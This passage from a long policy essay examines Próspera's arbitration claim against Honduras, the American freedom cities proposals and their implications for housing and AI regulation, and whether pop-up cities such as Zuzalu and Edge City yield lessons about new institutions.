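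Próspera argues that Honduras violated the treaty's requirement to give investors "fair and equitable treatment", which arbitrators have often read as protecting expectations that a state deliberately created. Honduras passed the law, marketed the zones abroad, approved this one and promised stability, so the company says it could reasonably expect to operate for at least 50 years. It also says Honduras broke a contract, the legal stability agreement of March 2021. Because the zone is still open, the company makes its expropriation claim conditionally, arguing that if Honduras considers the zone's rights extinct, then it has expropriated them without compensation.

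The stability agreement does not fully support the company's argument. As first signed, it protects the company until 15 January 2064 or until ten years after the repeal of the ZEDE law, whichever comes first. Honduras repealed the law in April 2022, so the protection would end in April 2032.

The company relies on Honduras's investment treaty with Kuwait to claim 50 years of legal stability, because it reads the treaty as promising Kuwaiti investors that long. CAFTA-DR's most-favoured-nation clause requires Honduras to treat American investors at least as well as investors from other countries, so the company claims the same period. If the tribunal rejects this reading and also finds that the company had no reasonable expectation of 50 years, the company could still win, but with a much shorter period of legal stability.

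Honduras replies that the stability agreement does not bind the state. Próspera's technical secretary, an official whom the zone's current charter ties closely to the company, signed the agreement. The parties amended it on 18 November 2021, ten days before an election whose likely winner had promised to repeal the ZEDE law. The company correctly answers that this law expressly gave the technical secretary the power to sign. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the agreement binds Honduras.

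The Supreme Court ruling helps Honduras less here than at home. Under international law, a state cannot excuse a treaty breach by citing its own law, so Honduras can be right about its constitution and still owe compensation. The ruling is more relevant to what the company could reasonably expect. Investors who arrived in 2017 knew, or should have known, that the court had struck down an almost identical law five years earlier. But they also knew that the same court had upheld the new version in 2014 and that officials were encouraging them to invest.

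### Why the tribunal did not insist on Honduran courts first

Honduras first tried to have the case dismissed because the company had never gone to a Honduran court. Traditional international law requires foreigners to try the local courts before they bring an international claim. The ICSID Convention reverses this rule but lets a state restore it. Honduras said it had done so in 1988, in a paragraph placed between the last article of the convention and the list of signatories when it printed the text in its official gazette. The tribunal rejected the objection on 26 February 2025, reasoning as follows:

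1. The 1988 paragraph was a valid condition, although Honduras had never notified ICSID of it or used it in any earlier case.
2. CAFTA-DR came later and contains a "no-U-turn" clause. Before starting arbitration, an investor must give up the right to begin or continue proceedings in local courts about the same measures.
3. Honduras cannot require investors to finish local proceedings and also require them to abandon those proceedings. The treaty prevails, because it is more recent and because the Honduran constitution ranks treaties above ordinary laws.
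4. Even without the treaty, a local lawsuit would have been pointless. The Supreme Court had since upheld the repeal and declared the whole framework void.

*A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, points out a gap in the third step. The treaty gives investors three years to file, so an investor could use the local courts for part of that time and then waive the right to continue. In a few cases, it might get a final ruling before the deadline.

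The fourth step also has a weakness. Honduras argued that the tribunal should ask whether a lawsuit looked hopeless in December 2022, when the company filed its claim. The tribunal said that it could consider everything known by the date of its decision, and that the rector's case was already pending in 2022 and would have led to the same result. But by the company's own account, the government packed the Supreme Court after December 2022. If so, the outcome of a lawsuit was less certain in 2022 than the tribunal assumed. This doesn't change the tribunal's decision, because the treaty clause was enough by itself.

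### Whether to split the case

The tribunal then had to decide whether to bifurcate the case, which means ruling first on objections to its own authority and hearing the merits only if those objections fail. States usually want this because an early win saves them years of legal fees. The tribunal ruled on the question in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), dated 19 March. It probably decided against bifurcation, since by September it was planning to inspect the company's investments on site, and such evidence mostly bears on the merits.

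Tribunals generally split a case when an objection is serious, could dispose of most of the dispute, and rests on different evidence from the merits. The last condition was probably the difficult one here, because whether the stability agreement binds Honduras affects both the tribunal's authority and whether Honduras broke a promise. In 2025 the tribunal had already said this issue needed more argument and evidence. Splitting the proceedings could have meant hearing the same witnesses twice.

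Another Honduran case shows what a state can gain when a tribunal splits a case and considers the state's objections first. JLL Capital, a Mexican company, was claiming $460 million from Honduras, which says the tribunal agreed to such a split and that its objections included the one about local courts. Sarmiento (2026), in *Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital*, reports that in October the tribunal found it had no authority to hear the claim. This may give Honduras some hope, but the outcome is weak evidence for how the Próspera case will end, because CAFTA-DR protects only investors from its member countries, which do not include Mexico, and Próspera's tribunal has already rejected the local-courts objection.

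### $10.8 billion or $1.63 billion

Most reports have put the claim at about $10.8 billion since the company filed its case. *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (April 2026), from IISD, a Canadian think tank that studies investment treaties, still used that figure. But the company had asked for $1.63 billion in its memorial of October 2025. The memorial also includes a figure of $10.6 billion and explains where it comes from.

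The larger figure is the company's estimate of what its plans would have been worth if they had succeeded. Its 2020 financial plan had four scenarios for growth by 2049. In 2025 its experts calculated the present value of the future profits in each.

| Scenario | Land (acres) | Population | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 978 | 80,047 | $1.4 billion |
| Expected | 4,058 | 332,111 | $4.7 billion |
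| Optimistic | 10,058 | 823,145 | $9.9 billion |
| Full upside | 30,058 | 1,646,939 | $26.4 billion |

The average is $10.6 billion, of which $6.6 billion comes from the last scenario, a city of 1.6 million people that would rival the capital, Tegucigalpa. The company's own "expected" scenario is worth less than half the average.

The company is asking for the smaller figure. The experts estimate that the business would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal. In that estimate, they allow for the fact that many young companies fail by giving the first phase on Roatán and the mainland site at La Ceiba a 69.8 per cent chance of success each. Expansion on Roatán has a 48.7 per cent chance, because it depends on the first phase succeeding and then has its own 69.8 per cent chance. The experts then subtract $63.7 million, the value they put on what the company still has, almost all of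 it land and buildings, which leaves $1.63 billion. The company wants another $1 million for threats and damage to its reputation.

These odds look generous. They come from American data on how many management and property firms survive for five years, excluding voluntary closures. The experts justify using this data by saying that Próspera is about as stable as the United States. Lowering the company's compensation because of the repeal would be unfair, since the repeal is what it is complaining about. But founding a city is much riskier than managing office buildings, whatever the government does. The company calls its estimate conservative, partly because the estimate leaves out further sites the company might have developed.

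The subtraction also looks doubtful, because the experts value the present business at roughly the price of its property, as though the zone had no future. The zone is still open and signing agreements with partners, and in *Honduras Próspera* its founder, Brimen, counts 2,399 residents as of March 2026. Most of them probably live elsewhere, since the count includes everyone with any kind of residency agreement. Still, if the zone is worth more today than the experts estimate, Honduras has cost its owners less.

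Even the smaller figure is about 4 per cent of Honduras's annual GDP. The company first asks the tribunal to restore its rights for the whole promised period, and seeks money only as an alternative. The treaty, however, allows Honduras to pay instead of restoring those rights.

### A friendlier president and a treason complaint

Castro's government had tried to leave the arbitration system by giving notice in February 2024 that it was withdrawing from the ICSID Convention. The withdrawal took effect that August, but the company's case continued because it had filed its claim before then. New American investors could still sue, because CAFTA-DR also allows arbitration under United Nations rules.

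Nasry Asfura of the National Party, endorsed by Donald Trump, won the November 2025 presidential election by less than one percentage point. On 6 March 2026 he signed the ICSID Convention again, and ICSID (2026) quoted the World Bank's president calling this a sign that Honduras was "open for business". ICSID (2026) announced that Honduras had deposited its ratification on 17 July. Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026) reported that membership took effect on 16 August, shielding future investments. In El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026), the head of the central bank said membership provided "clear rules". IISD reports that Indigenous and human rights groups opposed the return because they say the arbitration system favours multinational capital over collective rights and control of territory.

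The ratification of 17 July did not settle the dispute with Próspera, and Asfura has not revived the zones, although his party created them. Cruz (2026) wrote in late September, in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, that they remained "legally void" even though Honduras was back in ICSID. Asfura's government seems to want foreign investors' trust without the unpopularity that reviving the zones would bring.

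The conflict grew worse in September, after Próspera swore in Alberto Hernández Franks as its "Fiscal Civil", or civil prosecutor. *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, responded with a criminal complaint accusing Hernández Franks and Jorge Colindres, the zone's technical secretary, of treason and usurping public office. Aspra argues that the Supreme Court voided the framework from the start, so no appointment under it can be valid. The complaint asks prosecutors to investigate and is not yet a charge.

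The threat fits the state's position in the arbitration. If technical secretaries never held public office, the one who signed the stability agreement could not have bound Honduras. But the threat may also help the company, which already lists threats of prosecution under Castro among its grievances and can now point out that a government friendly to investors has made a similar one.

El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that Próspera responded on 22 September by proposing talks that would include the attorney general's office. The National Anti-Corruption Council, a Honduran watchdog, had called for dialogue a few days earlier. Ortega (2026), in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*, reports that its director wanted the talks to start from the Supreme Court ruling. This would be difficult for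 Próspera, which maintains that it kept its rights despite the ruling. Próspera ZEDE bases this on the constitution's ban on retroactive laws and on the two treaties, and says it still has all its original authority. Próspera is more cautious with investors, warning them of political instability, violence and expropriation.

Aspra also said that the arbitrators' site visit, planned for October, would cover Roatán and La Ceiba. By early December there were no public reports of an award, a settlement, or charges against the two men. At the end of October, Tercera Información reported that Honduran popular movements were mobilising against a new push for the zones.

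### Consent to a zone and the power to end one

The people who sign Próspera's agreement of coexistence consent to its rules, but the ZEDE law had only a weak test of whether anyone else consented. It exempted sparsely populated land from a plebiscite, which makes sense if only the people on the site are affected. The residents of Crawfish Rock, next to the site, would have lived with the traffic, the towers and the rising land prices, but a population count of the zone would not have included them. They would have had a vote if the law had required a plebiscite of everyone within a certain distance of the boundary.

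Hondurans as a whole consented through Congress in 2013 and withdrew their consent the same way in 2022. The company's case depends on the first vote limiting the second. Investors can reasonably argue that nobody would build a city under rules that might last only until the next election. But Honduras elects a president every four years, so a 50-year promise binds the winners of about twelve elections. Romer wanted a richer foreign state to guarantee such promises. At Próspera, a treaty and three arbitrators provide the guarantee. Unlike a government, the arbitrators can only rule on the claim before them and cannot renegotiate when the population changes its mind.

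The case also shows that a repeal achieves little by itself. Próspera has survived for more than four years since Honduras repealed the law behind it, partly because closing it by force would strengthen its claim for damages. Honduras has also lost its means of supervising the zone, because the repeal removed the legal basis of the oversight committee, whose silence counts as approval under the zone's charter. Malaysia, by contrast, shut Network School within two weeks of the first public complaints, because the school had only licences, which the city council could revoke.

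Honduras could have ended the zones more slowly, which might have cost it much less. The ZEDE law already let existing investors keep their terms for at least ten years after a repeal. Congress could have banned new zones, kept the supervisors and let Próspera's privileges expire in 2032. The company could still have claimed its 50 years under the Kuwaiti treaty, but it would have been harder to show that Honduras had broken its word.

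## Praxis and the American proposals for freedom cities

Próspera depended on Honduras, a small country that later withdrew its support. Other founders have sought a more powerful backer in the United States, approaching first a state governor and then the White House. They have drawn up bills, maps and job forecasts, but have not yet built a city.

### Nevada's Innovation Zones

In early 2021 Steve Sisolak, then governor of Nevada, proposed letting technology companies create local governments. A company would qualify if it owned a very large tract of undeveloped land and promised to invest heavily in it. Its "Innovation Zone" would then take over the work of the surrounding county, with power to levy taxes and run courts and schools. The governor would appoint the first supervisors, mostly from the company's nominees. Eligible industries included AI, robotics, blockchains and biometrics,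 but the proposal did not relax the rules on their technology.

The obvious applicant was Blockchains, a cryptocurrency company that owned a large part of Storey County, near Reno, and wanted to build a town there that ran on digital money. The county's commissioners did not want to lose the territory to a rival government, and critics asked where the water would come from. Legislators had little time to consider such a large change. That spring Sisolak settled for a study instead of a bill, and the company gave up later in the year. Unlike Crawfish Rock, Storey County already had elected officials whom the state found hard to ignore.

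### Praxis and its changing patrons

Praxis is the project of Dryden Brown, one of the speakers at Zuzalu. He first wanted to build on the Mediterranean, where a friendly government would grant land and some autonomy. In 2024 he went to Greenland and talked publicly about buying it. By 2025 Praxis, which had sought distance from existing states, was offering its services to the United States by promoting a city for defence and space companies on the Californian coast, close to a military launch site.

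Praxis has announced far more funding than it has received. Investors had pledged most of the large financing package it publicised in 2024, but would pay it only as the project met agreed milestones. The venture capital Praxis had raised by then was a small fraction of that package. Its backers included Pronomos Capital, the charter-city fund that also invested in Próspera. By the end of 2025 Praxis had an online membership and had held dinners and parties, but it had not begun building a city.

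The Greenland idea persisted after Brown's visit. Headley (2026), in *Despite some outside activity, Trump hasn’t moved to advance ‘freedom cities’*, reports that in April 2025 technology investors were promoting a "freedom city" there, to be built if the United States acquired the island. Schroer (2026), in *Donald Trump’s ‘Freedom Cities’ Aren’t Working Out*, a hostile commentary from the German newspaper Taz, writes that some of these investors liked the climate because it would cool server farms.

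### Trump's pledge and the groups behind it

Donald Trump first promised freedom cities in a campaign video in March 2023. He said he would hold a contest and charter up to ten new cities on less than half of one per cent of federal land. The federal government owns about 640 million acres, so the limit would allow around 5,000 square miles, roughly the area of Connecticut. Trump spoke mostly about homes, families and the frontier, and said little about the cities' governance.

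Others filled in the details after he won the 2024 election:

- **The Frontier Foundation**, co-founded by the entrepreneur Nick Allen, wants each city to specialise in an industry such as semiconductors, drones or nuclear energy.
- **The American Enterprise Institute (AEI)**, a conservative think tank in Washington, is mainly interested in housing.
- **The Charter Cities Institute**, run by Mark Lutter, wants lighter regulation of several industries at once.
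- **The Freedom Cities Coalition** has the closest ties to Próspera. NeWay Capital, a firm connected with the Honduran zone, founded it, according to Richards (2025), in a Colorado community newspaper that opposes the plan. Próspera's chief of staff, Trey Goff, has lobbied with it in Washington.

The Colorado Sun (2025) names Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman as backers of the coalition. All three have also invested in Pronomos or the gene-therapy company Minicircle, so the campaign shares investors with Próspera.

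None of these proposals came from d/acc. Lutter knows Buterin, but his paper on freedom cities never mentions defensive acceleration. It aims to help America compete with China and proposes tax breaks for makers of surveillance drones, a technology few d/acc supporters would call decentralising. Buterin has said he fears technologists taking over governments.

### Leasing the land or selling it

The promoters disagree about who should own the land, and the answer largely determines which laws would apply.

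Tom W. Bell, a law professor at Chapman University, drafted a Freedom Cities Act under which the federal government would keep ownership of the land. The act would use Congress's constitutional power over federal property to create federal enclaves, where state law mostly does not apply, as on many military bases. Companies would hold 99-year leases, and a trust would give them and their residents a form of title. Bloomberg Government's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* (2025) reports that the secretaries of Commerce, Treasury and the Interior would govern the cities.

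The draft also includes a provision, quoted by Richards, under which many federal laws would be "waived, modified or adjusted", including the tax code, the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act, the Affordable Care Act and the main laws on wages and workplace safety. According to The Colorado Sun, the cities would regulate themselves under the oversight of a board, and residents could vote on local issues.

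Andrew Mergen, who teaches environmental law at Harvard, told Bloomberg Government that Congress has the authority to exempt freedom cities from environmental laws. It has often done so for particular projects, though never on this scale. The draft's other legal support, the Antiquities Act of 1906, looks weaker. Presidents use the act to protect monuments and sites of scientific interest, and a court might question whether it covers a semiconductor town.

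The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) proposes selling the federal land instead. *Freedom Cities* (2025) describes new municipalities that private developers would build over 5 to 25 years. AEI's full report (2025) identifies 520 square miles in the West, enough for twenty cities, and argues that a 1976 law on public land already permits the sales. But buyers would lose the protection of federal ownership. Kellen Zale, a law professor at the University of Houston, told The Colorado Sun that most land sold this way would come under county control. Pitkin County, which includes Aspen, was already planning strict zoning for more than half a million federal acres in case anyone bought them.

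Another possibility is an interstate compact, an agreement between states that can gain the force of federal law if Congress consents to it. Two neighbouring states could use one to set up a shared district with its own rules on business and tax. The host states would then be partners in the district, whereas under Bell's draft the federal government would only pay them to maintain the surrounding roads.

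Lutter (2025), in *Freedom Cities*, asks Congress to let the heads of the health and transport departments and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waive or speed up their rules inside the cities. The National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a study of a project's effects before the government approves it, would not apply. Private landowners could turn their property into a freedom city, and towns could vote to become one. A task force led by the White House would choose the sites and give final approval. The paper lists "regulatory arbitrage" among the advantages of a site in Utah.

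Lutter told The Colorado Sun that a state's governor should be able to veto a city, and that agencies such as the transport department should have vetoes too. But his paper's key legislative provisions include no veto for governors, and its housing plan would override local zoning. Under its proposals, a city could also expand with the consent of adjacent landowners, whatever the other neighbours thought, which would repeat the Crawfish Rock problem.

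### What the proposals offer AI

Lutter's paper includes no exemption for developing AI models. It mentions AI often, mostly as a source of demand for electricity, and the effects of its proposals on AI and related technologies vary considerably.

| Technology | What Lutter proposes | Effect on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | A 30 per cent tax credit for research, and space in a technology hub in San Francisco | None specified |
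| AI-based medicines | One to two years off early human trials, once laboratory and animal tests show safety | Lighter drug regulation |
| Data centres | Cheap, steady power from new reactors and other sources | No environmental review; reactor licensing in 12 to 18 months |
| Drones | Flight corridors, with approval to fly out of the operator's sight in under 3 months | Faster FAA approval |
| Self-driving cars | Test tracks on an island park in Detroit | Simpler zoning and environmental review |
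| Robots | A passing mention as suppliers to drone makers | None specified |

Bell's draft is similar in this respect. Its selection criteria favour bids that promise innovation in "nuclear and data centers", but none of the laws that Richards and Bloomberg Government list concerns AI. The coalition's pitch, which The New American's *Plans for Deregulated “Freedom Cities” Moving Forward* reproduces, offers testbeds for autonomous vehicles and advanced nuclear power.

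Under Bell's draft, federal rules would override state law inside the city. This provision could matter more to an AI company than any other in the draft, because states have passed most of America's binding rules on AI. A laboratory that moved in would not be subject to the host state's AI rules, even though the provision does not mention AI, but other states could still regulate what it sold to their residents. Whether this would make AI less safe depends on what replaced the state rules, which the draft leaves largely to the city.

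Lutter's argument about electricity is the most practical one for the AI industry. He told The Colorado Sun that regulations made it hard to build the plants and power lines that AI needs. According to his paper, advanced reactor designs can spend more than ten years in review. A district with quicker licensing might well attract data centres, but a data centre needs power and a site, not its own legal system.

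### Houses, jobs and a counting error

The promoters' most popular argument is that freedom cities would provide more housing. AEI puts the national shortage at 4 to 8 million homes and points out that the country has not founded a major new city since Irvine, California, in 1971. *The Decent Idea Buried in Trump's Goofy 'Freedom Cities' Plan*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, supports selling federal land for homes because the government owns most of the land in the states where home prices rose fastest during the pandemic. Dwell's *"Freedom Cities" Won't Solve the Housing Crisis* repeats the usual reply that much federal land lies too far from existing cities for anyone to build there profitably. AEI avoids this objection by choosing sites near towns, where the land is more useful and more people already use it.

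Lutter also promises industry. He estimates that ten cities would bring in $94–99 billion of investment within four years and create 768,000–783,000 jobs. The investment figure assumes that each city builds 25,000 homes at $200,000 each, or $50 billion across all ten, and gets a small reactor for $3 billion. The United States, which takes ten years to review a reactor, would have to license and build ten of them in four years.

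The job figure has a plainer mistake, which is that it counts some indirect jobs twice. Lutter calculates 300,000 jobs from housing and 155,000 from energy, and describes both as "direct and indirect". In his summary, he relabels these jobs as direct and adds half as many again to account for indirect ones. This double-counting adds about 227,000 jobs. Without it, his total would be around 550,000, even if all the investment arrived.

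### Replies from the West

Some of the most detailed objections came from Colorado. AEI's map placed a possible city of about 370,000 people in the desert north of Grand Junction, in a county of 161,000. Scott Beilfuss, a city councilman, told The Colorado Sun that there was not enough water for the city and that the clay soil was unstable and expensive to build on. Local people use part of the area for mountain biking. They also remember Exxon's plan, around 1980, for a shale boom that would bring 1.75 million people to the area, which left behind the town of Battlement Mesa, now home to 5,402 people.

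AEI later gave up on Colorado, at least for now. The Senate bill it had hoped to use excluded land with grazing rights, and Edward Pinto, who co-directs AEI's housing programme, said the opportunity in the state was "nil".

Officials in Deschutes County, Oregon, another suggested site, disagreed about the idea. Patti Adair, a county commissioner, told Bloomberg Government that a city could work, though it might conflict with protecting the sage-grouse, a threatened bird. Her colleague Phil Chang said the obstacles to new housing were pipes, roads, materials and workers, not land. He also doubted that more land would lower prices, because they no longer had much to do with local wages. If Chang is right, a freedom city would have to solve the same building problems in a place with even less infrastructure.

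Other critics object to the form of government. The journalist Gil Duran, quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Network State Unveils Push for Corporate Dystopia Cities*, calls these places "cities without democracy" where owners would hold all the power. This is too strong for Bell's draft, which gives residents some votes, but those votes would count for little against three cabinet secretaries and a company holding a 99-year lease. Anselmi (2025), in *Trump’s “Freedom Cities” Are a Devious Scam*, compares the plan to old company towns. Allen's examples of Detroit and Toledo, cities that grew around one industry, make the comparison easier. A worker in a town's only industry, whose employer's allies set the labour rules, is also less free to leave than a remote worker in a pop-up city.

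Bell calls the cities "small safely-contained experiments in governance". He accepts that pollution could spread beyond them and says anyone it harmed would have grounds to complain. Tiebout made an exception for such spillovers in his own model, and the draft does little about them beyond leaving neighbours to object after the damage.

### Stalled in Washington

The movement came closest to getting land in June 2025, when Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, tried to add federal land sales to Trump's tax and spending bill. Lee spoke of creating "freedom zones". The Senate parliamentarian ruled that an earlier version of his text needed 60 votes, and Lee withdrew the amendment at the end of the month after protests and reluctance among Republicans from western states.

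When Headley checked in February 2026, no bill before Congress mentioned freedom cities, and Trump had not used the phrase in public since 2023. The Frontier Foundation insisted that drafts were circulating and that the White House treated the idea as a priority, but Headley rated Trump's promise "Stalled". Think tanks then pressed Trump to announce the first sites on 4 July, the country's 250th birthday. At the end of July, Schroer found that no law had yet passed.

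*History suggests there won't be enough political will for 'freedom cities'* (2026), written by two historians for The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites two earlier government programs as reasons to expect freedom cities to fail. In 1917 California began founding farm colonies for settlers without land. The first seemed to prosper, partly because its director had misled legislators about the accounts. The state spent $2.5 million on a second colony, then abandoned it during the farm depression of the 1920s. In the 1930s Franklin Roosevelt's government planned 100 model towns but built only three, where each home cost about ten times as much as a private house. Congress then cut off funding.

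The comparison is imperfect, since private investors would pay for most of a freedom city. But they would still rely on Washington to keep the exemptions in force for decades, and a later Congress could repeal them, as Honduras repealed its ZEDE law. American investors would have less protection than Próspera in one respect, because they could not take their own government to arbitration under a trade treaty.

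Technology companies are also seeking federal land in a more ordinary way, by applying for rights of way, a kind of permit to use public land. Raw Story's *Locals blindsided by Trump's secretive plans for public lands* (2026), citing The Washington Sun, reported in September that the Bureau of Land Management was reviewing at least 12 proposals for data centres and related infrastructure, covering more than 17,600 acres in six western states. One applicant, the nuclear start-up Valar Atomics, wants a 10,200-acre site near Green River, Utah, on the highway where Lutter had suggested a freedom city. Local officials in several states had not heard of the plans, so the neighbours' complaint is much the same as it is with a proposed new city.

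On 10 November the Interior Department published a plan to sell federal land to states, local governments and tribes, according to Planetizen's *Trump administration formally announces intend to sell federal land* (2026). Land sold to a state would come under that state's laws, the opposite of what Bell wants. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress a week earlier. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senator likely to chair the committee responsible for public land, has already denounced the sales.

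## Whether these places work as experiments in new institutions

Nobody has built any of the contained experiments in governance that Bell promises for federal land, but founders of pop-up cities and zones describe existing places as experiments of this kind. This is probably their best argument, because it gives people who would never live in such a place a reason to want a few of them to exist.

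### The case for trying things somewhere small

In *Let a thousand societies bloom*, Buterin starts from the fact that people hold incompatible ideas about how a society should work and rarely settle their differences by debate. A rich person with a strong idea can try to win over a whole country, or can build something small and see who comes. Buterin calls building small the "least risky" way to proceed. Founders who start from nothing give up the customers, colleagues and services of an existing city, so few do it lightly. The people who join have chosen to, and they bear most of the harm if the idea is bad. The founders also learn early whether the idea works, when only a few hundred people are living by it, whereas a political movement can gather millions of followers before anyone tries its programme.

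He fears the alternative, in which technologists take over a government and run a country on untested ideas from essays and podcasts. In his experience, people who start building communities lose interest in such takeovers. He names no examples, and the campaign for freedom cities is evidence against this. Praxis went from looking for land on the Mediterranean to courting the American government, and Próspera's chief of staff went to Washington to lobby.

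Buterin also points out that laws and voting systems get very few trials. A start-up can launch a product, fail and try again within a year, and investors will pay for the attempts. Nobody earns much by inventing a better way to elect a council, and a government that wants to try one usually has to try it on everybody.

Justice Louis Brandeis made a similar argument in a 1932 dissent. A 1925 Oklahoma law required anyone selling ice to have a licence, which a state commission could refuse if existing plants met the need. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Brandeis, joined by one colleague, thought the Court should have let Oklahoma find out whether it worked. He admitted that nobody knew whether limiting entry to an industry was wise, and listed reasons to doubt it. But he recalled that people used to say "as impossible as flying", until inventors proved them wrong by trial and error.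 He wrote that a state could likewise serve as a "laboratory". *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, a reference article on the case, explains that later decisions gave legislatures the broad authority he wanted, although the Court never formally overruled the majority.

Brandeis was defending a regulation and Bell wants to waive regulations, so the laboratory argument can be used for either purpose. Brandeis qualified it in two ways, saying a state may experiment "if its citizens choose" and "without risk to the rest of the country". Oklahoma's legislators answered to the whole state, including people who wanted to sell ice and could not. People had not moved to Oklahoma because of its ice licences, so its population was a reasonable sample of the people who might live under such a law elsewhere. The law was also easy to undo, because the commission could end an ice company's monopoly whenever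 the public interest required it. Próspera, by contrast, claims its privileges for 50 years.

### Five conditions for learning something

A small settlement can be pleasant and profitable without teaching outsiders anything. For them to learn from it, five conditions have to hold:

1. The residents live under rules that really differ from the rules elsewhere.
2. Somebody measures the outcomes and publishes them, including the bad ones.
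3. There is a fair comparison with similar people who live under ordinary rules over the same period.
4. Any harm stays inside. Outsiders never agreed to the trial, and a survey of residents will not pick up what it costs them.
5. Somebody with the power to adopt the result elsewhere is paying attention, and is free to reject it.

Edge City set itself a similar standard in its 2026 call for experiments. It wants experiments that test a real question with real people under real conditions, and it values failed ones if others can learn from them. It asks for a comparison in some of its suggested trials but does not require one for every experiment.

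| Place | Different rules | Measured outcomes | Fair comparison | Harm stays inside | Route to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuzalu | House customs | Polls and organisers' impressions | None | Apparently | Residents start their own events |
| Edge City | House customs, a few trial tools | Some health data | None for rules | Apparently | Other organisers copy it |
| Network School | The founder's rules, under Malaysian law | Head counts | None | Mostly | Srinivasan's next campus |
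| Próspera | Most civil law | The company's own figures | None | No | Its staff offer the model to other governments |
| Freedom cities | Many, on paper | None, as nobody has built one | None | Unknown | Congress |
| Shenzhen | Many | Official statistics | Weak | Unclear | The national government |
| Chinese zones of 2006 | Tax, land and loans | Censuses of firms | Good | Little sign of harm to nearby villages | National and provincial governments |

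Outside China, the places with the most freedom to change their rules are the ones most able to hurt outsiders. Zuzalu could do little damage because it made few important legal changes. Próspera made many, and Lynch's *Chasing Utopia, Startup Style* treats its claim against Honduras as a central problem with the model. If the company wins the $1.63 billion it seeks, Honduran taxpayers will pay for their Congress's decision to end the experiment. An experiment that costs that much to stop fails Brandeis's test, even if its residents like it. Some risks from new technology also cross borders, and keeping the site small does not contain them.

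### Who turns up

The most common gap is the lack of a fair comparison. People who move to a settlement because of its arrangements are bound to like them more than other people would, and it is easy to underestimate how much more.

Suppose enthusiasts like a new arrangement 95 per cent of the time, and everyone else likes it 20 per cent of the time. Suppose also that enthusiasts make up 90 per cent of a pop-up city of 200 people, but only 10 per cent of the general population.

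| | Enthusiasts | Of whom satisfied | Others | Of whom satisfied | All satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up city | 180 | 171 | 20 | 4 | 175 of 200, or 87.5% |
| General population | 20 | 19 | 180 | 36 | 55 of 200, or 27.5% |

The arrangement is the same in both rows, and so is each type's opinion of it. The organisers would accurately report that seven in eight residents were happy, but a government that copied the arrangement would find that nearly three in four people were not.

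Organisers who knew each resident's type could correct for this by giving the others' answers more weight, but they would have only 20 of those answers. If 4 of the 20 said yes, the usual margin of error would put satisfaction in the general population between about 12 and 43 per cent. In practice organisers would not know the types, because nobody has a reliable test for how much a person will enjoy living in a pop-up city.

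Departures make the problem worse. If 15 of the 25 unhappy residents leave before the survey, 175 of the remaining 185 are satisfied, or about 95 per cent. Srinivasan relies on the freedom to leave to protect residents from a bad founder, but when unhappy residents leave, their departure also removes evidence that the founder was bad.

The real gatherings resemble the example. When Zuzalu's organisers polled the residents, none said they would stay away from a second one. *Why run this in a pop-up city*, a personal note on health experiments at Edge City, describes people there as unusually curious, open to exploration and healthy by default, which makes them awkward subjects for a health study. Enthusiasm for one such community does not always carry over to another. Buterin reports that many Zuzalu regulars felt out of place at Network School, although the two have similar principles on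 paper.

He has a reasonable reply, which is that he doesn't expect most people to live in tribes or zones and wants different ways of living to exist so that people can choose between them. If the question is whether willing people can live well together, they are the right people to ask, and 87.5 per cent is the relevant figure. It misleads only when somebody proposes the arrangement for people who did not choose it, as the campaign for freedom cities does when it cites Próspera's experience as a qualification for writing American law.

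### What the organisers have found out

Self-selection does little harm to a test of software, because whether the software stops a resident from voting twice doesn't depend on who the resident is. Zupass, the identity system from Zuzalu, is the clearest success. Buterin judged that within two months it had become easier to use than many blockchain applications that were years old. Devcon's *Behind Zupass* (2024), a conference talk by a core developer, describes later work on the problems of running its proofs on more than 10,000 phones and other consumer devices. By then several Ethereum events had used Zupass, but its users were still mostly people who like cryptography, so its ease of use for anyone else remains a guess.

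The pop-ups have also taught organisers how to run them. Buterin still advises gathering about 200 people for one or two months, since he found that a group of 40 is too small to split into subcultures. He had been to enough gatherings of other sizes to compare them informally.

The advice on length has held up better than the advice on size. Zuegel (2024), who is planning a permanent Californian town called Esmeralda, co-organised the first Edge Esmeralda that summer and counted 1,300 people over the month. Two years later Edge City described an "800-person village". The larger gatherings evidently work well enough for people to keep buying tickets, so Buterin's figure of 200 looks more like a personal preference than a limit.

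Zuegel gives a good reason for holding the event. People who build a town wait years to learn whether they designed it well, and a month with residents can show them much sooner which spaces people use. Edge City says more than 160 children and family members came in 2025, which is a test Zuzalu never had. But a planner can learn little from a month in early summer about how schools would run in winter or how neighbours would handle disputes over property taxes.

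Most of the measured results have been about health and products. Edge City's best examples are a company that had residents wear neural caps for an hour a day over four weeks, and another that pooled data from hundreds of wearable devices to show the whole village's sleep and stress. The first later raised $10 million. The village gave these companies willing subjects who stayed in one place, but their results don't show whether new rules work. Even in health, there has been only "small incremental progress" on biotech questions since 2023, according to the note on Edge City's experiments. Zuzalu's residents plunged into the cold sea every morning in spring 2023, and three years later Edge City was still looking for somebody to study the practice with a control group.

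### Voting systems and competing insurers

The founders wanted most of all to reinvent institutions, but there is little record of them doing so. Nobody at Zuzalu tried to govern it by blockchain, and Buterin admits that interest in new forms of government tends to fade as the movement goes on. Edge City's 2026 list of experiments it would like to see includes prediction markets for planning, a village currency, and liquid democracy, which lets people delegate their vote to someone they trust. Edge City also sensibly proposes comparing delegated votes with direct ones. The list includes quadratic funding too, although the Zuzalu community had already used it to distribute grants in 2024.

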